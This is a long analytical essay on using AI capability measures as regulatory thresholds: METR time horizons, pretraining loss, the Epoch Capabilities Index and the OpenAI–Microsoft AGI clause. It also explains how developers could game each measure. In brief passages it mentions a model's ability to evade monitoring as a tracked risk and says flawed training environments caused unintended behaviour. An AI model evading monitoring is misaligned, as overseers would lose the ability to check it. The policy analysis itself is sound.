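A system with a 10-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as able as one with a 5-hour horizon, even though hours have a true zero and 10 hours is twice as long as 5. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compared models' horizons with their raw scores, the share of METR's tasks they completed. The horizon roughly doubled with each extra 6 percentage points, so it is approximately an exponential function of the score.

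The range of task lengths in the suite accounts for this figure. Going from one second to 30 hours takes about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, and a model that mastered one more doubling would gain about 6 points.

Lewis then asks what would follow if ability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so this one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which Lewis finds implausible. By his rule of thumb, the upgrade raised the raw score by only about 8 points. Measured by the 80% horizon, the upgrade is worth 40% of all earlier progress, but any quantity that keeps doubling will soon produce the same implausible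 result.

He suggests that the exponential trend reflects human completion times more than AI progress. Studies of human test-takers find that completion times vary by multiples, so a slightly harder task may take the same person several times as long. A steady rise in AI ability would then look like exponential growth when measured in human hours. The length of a task would also depend on the workers, so a task that takes one group 2 hours could take another group 1 hour or 4 hours.

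As Lewis accepts, the exponential trend is still a real finding, because METR timed the people separately from testing the AI. If hard tasks had taken people only slightly longer than easy ones, the horizon would have grown slowly. A METR researcher commenting on *How to game the METR plot* added that many other curves give the same exponential trend. Working time also matters in its own right, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis concedes that doing tasks twice as long might be something like being twice as productive, but he doubts the two are closely linked. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

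Lewis's argument affects thresholds less than it affects claims about the speed of progress. Whether a model reaches "at least 100 hours" depends only on order, so the result is the same whether one records hours, logarithms of hours or the corresponding raw score. The argument does affect rules that use distances, such as one that requires new tests whenever a model is "twice as capable" as the last. It also matters for safety margins. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a warning level at half the threshold gives only 3.6 months' notice, even though half sounds like a generous margin.

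Logarithms don't fully solve the problem of distances either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used the data to estimate how difficulty for an AI increases with task length, rather than assuming that each doubling of length adds the same amount. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay straight for tasks longer than the current ones, and a one-month threshold would fall in that range.

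### An average expressed in hours

The standard method can also violate dominance by giving a lower horizon to a model that does at least as well on every task and better on some. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A trigger set at 10 hours would have covered the real model but not the edited one.

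This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures makes all of it shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve becomes steeper and the 50% point moves back. The 80% horizon instead almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Using the same slope β for every model avoids this, because an extra pass can then only raise the horizon. It also gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit. But with β fixed, the horizon depends only on the weighted total of passes, and METR weights tasks by how many similar tasks are in the suite, not by how long they are. Passing a one-minute task counts as much as passing a ten-hour task with the same weight. The time horizon is then a compensatory rule that converts a weighted average of passes into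 hours, and the mix of tasks in the suite determines how much a pass on one task makes up for a failure on another.

*How to game the METR plot* illustrates this by reproducing the upward trend from each model's overall accuracy, without information about which tasks it passed. The post also shows how uneven the results behind one figure can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, succeeded on almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests.

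A model rarely has a 50% chance of success on every task near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the figure changes with the method

Suppose safeguards are required once a model's time horizon reaches 8 hours, a normal working day. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several ways, and whether the safeguards apply to it depends on which calculation the drafters choose.

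| Method | Opus 4.6's horizon | Reaches 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, 50% success | 12 hours | yes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | yes |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | no |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | no |
| 80% success | about 1 hour 10 minutes | no |

Measurements of task length contain large errors, and the right adjustment for them is uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be too high, which tends to inflate the horizons of the best models.

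The figure for private tasks leaves out the 34 tasks that METR has made public, which lowers the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, which shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Opus 4.6 did far better there than Opus 4.5, and it passed every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

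METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast time horizons are growing than of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual workers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A capability threshold depends on the length of the horizon, so at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would trigger safeguards about four months too early or too late.

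### Whose hours, and how many

The workers METR times resemble new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project they are joining. METR says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a system can do what an experienced professional does in a day. Lewis reports that on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, METR's staff, who know the code, were about ten times as fast as outside contractors.

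Human time also doesn't measure how results improve with a longer time budget. In the 2024 RE-Bench results, agents were ahead of human experts when given two hours but behind them when given 32. The time horizon compares tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't require a single time limit, but it leaves out how long the AI takes, which matters if speed is part of the danger.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on its own research tasks of two to four hours. That would imply a 50% horizon of roughly that length, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It finds that METR-style horizons extrapolated from a general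 capability index were 33 times as long as those derived from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as those derived from Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR's tasks are also much tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

### Gaming a threshold in hours

A developer that wants to avoid safeguards could easily get a short horizon by choosing messy tasks, which it could fairly describe as more realistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the original tasks. A developer that wants a long horizon to impress investors could train on tasks like METR's. The topics of the HCAST tasks are public. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell, so passing one or two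 more tasks could change the result noticeably.

A regulator could fix the suite and keep it secret, but it would still have to add harder tasks as models improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new version of the suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean the revision changed what the horizon measured.

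A time-horizon threshold also depends on how its drafters define a task. METR counts work as one task only if people cannot trivially divide it, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This prevents a developer from lengthening a task by adding more problems of the same kind. But a developer subject to a threshold could argue that a 40-hour project is twenty 2-hour tasks, and no formula determines where one task ends.

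Changing the required reliability can shift the horizon even more. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, so a threshold that required near-perfect reliability would exempt nearly any model. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on the method.

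For dangerous tasks, a 50% success threshold may already be too strict, because an attacker can try again after a failure. But retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, with independent attempts, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task would be all passes or all failures, whereas the actual figure was 83%. Retrying makes success nearly certain on a task that the system sometimes completes, but it does little for the many tasks on which the system always fails.

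People also fail long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI success rates with the human rate at each task length, rather than with a fixed percentage. By this measure, AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If a policy required AI to be "as reliable as a person", paying the people in the comparison more could make the requirement harder to meet.

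The choice of workers directly affects the result, because halving every human time halves every horizon. If METR's own staff had set the times and were ten times as fast on every task, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to less than 3 hours. A developer could also count only successful human attempts, as METR does. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

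Fixing the workers in advance would limit this kind of gaming, but timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Given METR's estimate of how much attempts vary, the average of two would be within a factor of 2 of the task's true length only about 80% of the time. Eight attempts per task would narrow this to a factor of about 1.4 but cost four times as much.

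Timing people on longer tasks would cost even more. At the same hourly cost, two attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks would cost more than five million dollars, assuming 167 working hours in a month. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working month in less than ten months, so a regulator that wants a threshold at that level would have to start timing people well before any model came close to it.

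## Pretraining loss and the Epoch Capabilities Index as proposed limits

Timing people on month-long tasks takes so long that models may pass a threshold before its tests are ready. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed limits based on two measures that need no human workers. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The other is a capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Several well-known models rank in a different order on the two measures.

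### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and the training rewards good results.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, another way of stating loss, and to use it in shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

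Pachocki's proposal is for all the companies to accept the same limits, defined partly by loss and partly by other measures. Each company would promise to stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki linked some loss levels to abilities. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

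Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader demand. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

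Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since requiring safeguards first would constrain companies, but without a number nobody could tell whether a company had ignored the requirement.

Perplexity, the essay's measure, also fits the essay's first principle badly, because a limit relative to people needs a human value on the same scale. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but people do not normally assign a probability to every possible next fragment of a program, so there is no obvious human level of perplexity.

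The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's figures and called on Anthropic to publish its own. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), he complained that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability without naming a concrete metric. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

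Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026): a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. For now, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at each company but not the loss values themselves. A common limit of, say, 0.70 would therefore mean something different at each company.

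### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss uses only the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

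Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.25, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, 0.77, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in capability. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% (the geometric mean). The model that Pachocki credits with new mathematics has a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. He expects further transformative abilities in a range that includes 0.69, where the typical probability is 50%.

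Pretraining loss has a true zero, perfect prediction, but it is a ratio scale only for measuring prediction. Halving a model's loss would not double whatever people mean by its ability. Lewis compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

A model's loss also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 20 for each. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20 longer ones, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give them the same score. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new set of tokens introduced with GPT-4o. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer on average, the figures would understate progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

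Training data causes a similar difficulty, since a model trained on more code will predict code better even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text can't be compared fairly between models trained on different data. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. At least at this scale, more of the progress therefore came from changes in data, which make loss hard to compare.

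Pretraining loss still has advantages as a limit. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so they would learn that they had crossed a limit while they could still delay that stage.

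### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (2025). The method is a form of item response theory, which modern test designers use to score people who answered different questions. The index assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows

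score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

This puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even when two models have no test in common. Suppose every slope is 1, and model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark while model B scores 73%. A is then one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B is one unit above it. B scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above B. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so C is one unit above that benchmark and four units above A. In practice, a computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available scores.

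Epoch AI sets the units by convention, stretching and shifting the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lewis notes that an earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. The scale has no true zero, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences in points can still predict benchmark scores. For example, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 50% on a benchmark and GPT-5 gets 88%, the formula predicts 73% for a model at 140 and 95% for a model at 160.

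Epoch AI can defend a single number the way psychologists defend IQ, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The index also remains usable as old benchmarks become too easy, since Epoch can add new ones without retesting every old model. But the index is compensatory, so a model's strengths can offset its weaknesses and hide an uneven profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A limit of 165 on the overall index would stop Astra and allow Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 is better at the work AI research most depends on.

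### Loss and the index order models differently

Kaplan's central evidence is a set of models whose capability does not track their pretraining loss. His capability figures come from Anthropic's own version of the index, described in an online note titled *Epoch AI*. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks connect the public and private data, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Still, the public scores for these models, which date from about the end of 2025, show nearly the same pattern.

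| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024 update) | nearly equal | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

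Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margins of error in Epoch AI's public figures for o3 (144 to 149) and GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) do not overlap.

A limit on loss is a floor, since lower loss indicates a more advanced model. A floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a cap of 145 on either index would have done the reverse. Because the two measures rank these models differently, the choice of measure decides which company has to wait, or in this case which of one company's products.

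A defender of loss could reply that GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3, because a developer could have added reinforcement learning to the stronger base. On that view, a limit on loss restricts a model's potential, while a limit on the index restricts its current capabilities. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a company deciding whether to begin the second stage of training, but much less so for a regulator worried about a finished product. The record also suggests that the second stage can greatly improve an ordinary base. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss figures changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Over the same period, the public index rose from 126 to 152.

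### Lewis's objections to the index

The index looks like an interval scale, on which every point represents the same amount of ability. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI assumed because it is conventional. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit benchmark results equally well but give different intervals.

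Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. With the logistic curve, the two steps between them are equal, so if the first runs from 130 to 150, the second ends at 170. With a curve based on the normal distribution, the same scores make the second step about a fifth smaller, so it ends at about 166.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because other curves would leave the broad picture much the same. He worries more about where the benchmarks come from. Designers choose tests that separate current models from one another and from those expected soon, so the measure changes along with the systems it measures. If progress slowed while each new benchmark spread a narrower range of ability over its full range of scores, models would keep climbing from low to high scores on one test after another, and a chart of those scores would show steady progress. If new benchmarks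 covered wider and wider ranges, progress could speed up without the chart showing it.

The slopes in the formula are supposed to correct for this, since a benchmark that covers a narrow range gets a steep slope. But the correction works only if the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, and Lewis doubts that it does. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

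As with time horizons, the objection matters little for a fixed limit, which depends mostly on the order of the models, but it matters more for evolving limits. A rule that raised the limit by five points each time monitoring improved would assume that five points represent the same difference in capability at 150 as at 170. A rule that set the limit a certain distance above human level would have the same problem, and someone would first have to score human performance on the same scale.

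### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI thinks the acceleration is real. It found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with the change around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicts later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of the four: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and a score combining several mathematics tests. The best fit had separate straight lines for models that reason at length before answering and those that do not. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

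To check whether frequent releases had created the pattern, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values that fill the gaps between releases, and it reached the same conclusions. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This coding test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning, though there were also few early results to compare. Epoch AI accepts that the speed-up may be limited to areas like mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers.

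Lewis suspects that the index and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024 because they share measurement problems, in which case their agreement proves little. A breakdown by company gives some reason to doubt this. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's best public score was about 150 by then, whereas OpenAI's was about 128 just before its speed-up. If a distortion in the scale had caused the speed-ups, they should have occurred at about the same score. The data are sparse, but they better fit a change in training methods that reached the companies at different times.

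The acceleration appears to come much later when measured by pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, used the figures OpenAI had published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's 2024 acceleration on the index happened entirely within the earlier period, when loss barely moved.

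The calculation shows that OpenAI's base models have recently been improving much faster than before at predicting a fixed sample of its code. It doesn't show that their ability is growing seven times as fast, since the same fall in loss may mean different gains in ability at different levels. It also doesn't identify the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) proposes the unexciting explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, so that two years of research took effect at once in a model from about March 2026. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

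How soon a limit would take effect depends on which explanation is right. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, but would take almost three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right, the recent rate is partly due to catching up and may not last.

### Staying under each limit

Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model, because loss depends partly on how the company organises training and how the test is formatted. For example, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage with a different name. Its loss on code would be high when evaluators measured it, but the finished model could still be excellent at programming. Longer tokens would also raise the loss. In the earlier example, they raised it from 0.80 to 1.00, enough to clear a floor of 0.90, without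 changing how well the model predicted the passage.

A company could shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning without breaking the rule. Once it reached the loss floor, it could keep its base model and put all further effort into reinforcement learning, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers does not lower its loss either, so the limit would not cover those gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that laws which assumed progress would come from larger-scale pretraining might miss models that improve in other ways.

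Doing more reinforcement learning to get around a limit on pretraining could be more dangerous than the pretraining itself. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce behaviour its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that, according to the company, flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also mentions a concern from Kaplan's reply that companies could use the time at the limit to find better ways to pretrain, then make a large jump at once when the limit loosened.

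The index covers gains from both stages, so moving effort between them would not evade it. But it depends on elicitation, because each score is for a model at particular settings. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and a developer could report a lower setting instead. A developer could also choose the benchmarks, since the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists as an advantage that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of them. This choice would hardly matter if ability were a single quantity, but it matters a lot for an uneven model. Astra would score 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, so the choice could put it above or below a limit of 167.

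A company with its own version of the index has even more freedom, because outsiders cannot check scores on private tests. Versions produced honestly also differ. With a limit of 148, o3 would be over it on Anthropic's index and under it on Epoch AI's. A law would have to name one version, fix its benchmarks for a period and specify the settings. It would also have to deal with uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro's public score is 154, with a margin of error from 152 to 158, so a limit of 155 would fall within that margin.

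### A rule for when the measures disagree

Kaplan's proposal to use several measures would make most of these tactics less rewarding, because a company that kept one number down would still have to worry about the others. But using several measures requires a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule matters most when the measures give different results. With a loss floor of 0.89 and a limit of 145 on Anthropic's index, the two OpenAI models give four different patterns.

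| Rule | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | stopped | allowed |
| Index alone | allowed | stopped |
| Either limit is enough (disjunctive) | stopped | stopped |
| Both limits are needed (conjunctive) | allowed | allowed |

The conjunctive rule would be the easiest to evade, because a developer would only need to keep its model's loss above the floor, which takes the least effort of the tactics Kaplan describes. A weighted sum would need an exchange rate between loss and index points. GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 by 0.026 on loss and behind by 12 points on the index, so the two would tie if each point were worth about 0.002 of loss. The data give no reason to prefer that rate to any other. GPT-4o and o1 differ by 15.5 index points but have almost the same loss.

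Kaplan's other measures are even less suited to being added together. A model that can evade monitoring is a concern however low its overall score, and it would be strange to let slow progress in AI research offset that concern. A disjunctive rule, which is triggered when any one measure passes its limit, prevents this offsetting. It also stops developers from using reinforcement learning to get around the limits, but it produces more false alarms.

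Drafters could reduce that burden by giving each measure a different consequence. Crossing the loss floor could require a full set of tests before reinforcement learning starts, while a high index score or a demonstrated ability to evade monitoring could require a halt. Under these rules, GPT-4.5 would have needed extra testing but would not have been automatically delayed. A model like o3, built through reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss, would not have triggered the early tests, so developers would also have to repeat the other measurements at fixed intervals during reinforcement learning.

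## Economic value as the common unit: the OpenAI and Microsoft contract and tests on paid work

Abilities have no common unit, but markets price very different kinds of work, so money is an obvious candidate. OpenAI has relied on economic value since its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Psychometric definitions list the mental abilities an AGI must have, whereas the charter only requires a system to be better than humans at most of the work people pay for.

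OpenAI's charter includes a safety commitment that depends on this definition. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. For several years, what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology also depended on whether AGI had been reached.

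### How the AGI clause worked and how it ended

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft would commercialise some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level and master more fields than any one human, regardless of what each field is worth. The contract used the definition in OpenAI's charter, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

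The companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. Willison traces this to The Information, a technology news outlet, which described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit as an additional condition, so the systems would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The companies gave no profit figure when they announced new terms in October 2025 and April 2026, so the $100 billion figure depends on The Information's report.

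Profit is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it depends on the business as much as on the technology. A developer that gave away an extremely capable model would earn nothing from it, and one that spent all its income on computing could postpone profit for years. The contract reportedly required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast them.

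In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived, so the definition mattered less than before. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use.

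The companies kept the clause for another six months. In a joint statement in February, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. In April, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement contains no AGI trigger, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force.

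OpenAI and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, replaced a capability threshold with dates and a cap that an accountant can check. Regulators can't easily do the same for safeguards, because a date has no connection to what a system can do.

### Prices as exchange rates

If an hour of legal work costs $200 and an hour of bookkeeping costs $50, one hour of legal work has the same market value as four of bookkeeping. An evaluator can add up the value of all paid work and calculate what share of it a system does better than people. This is a compensatory rule, but its weights come from millions of buyers and sellers instead of a test designer. Under METR's unit, human hours, an hour of legal work would count the same as an hour of bookkeeping.

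Money has a true zero, so it is a ratio scale for what buyers pay, but it isn't one for ability: twice the pay doesn't mean twice the ability. In Lewis's example, the greatest football players run only a little faster than typical professionals but can earn many times as much over their careers. A slight improvement in an AI could multiply the value of its work in a market like this, while a large improvement might add almost nothing in other markets.

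Prices also leave out unpaid work. An AI that became better than people at raising children at home would score no higher on this measure unless it also became better at paid childcare.

Economic value also leaves out harm, which is a more serious omission for a safety threshold. Designing a pathogen is not a lawful occupation with published wages, so an AI could become very good at it without any change in the share of economically valuable work it can do. Even for lawful services, the price usually excludes damage to third parties.

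Prices can mislead when skills matter only in combination. Suppose a cyberattack requires finding a software flaw, exploiting it and avoiding detection, and employers pay equally for each skill. A system with two of these skills would get two thirds of the credit, although it couldn't carry out the attack alone. The third skill would add only another third, but the system could then carry out the attack by itself.

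### A price cut can uncross the threshold

Prices change, partly because of AI itself. Suppose an AI outperforms people at work worth 60 of the economy's 100 units, so it crosses a threshold set at "most" of the work. Competition among AI providers then cuts the price of that work by 90%, while the amount of work and all other prices stay the same.

| | Before the price cut | After the price cut |
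|---|---|---|
| Value of the work the AI does better | 60 | 6 |
| Value of all other work | 40 | 40 |
| Total value | 100 | 46 |
| AI's share | 60% | 13% |

The system is now far below the threshold, although its abilities have not changed. Economists call this an index-number problem. To add up different kinds of goods, they have to weight each by its price, and the total depends on which date's prices they use.

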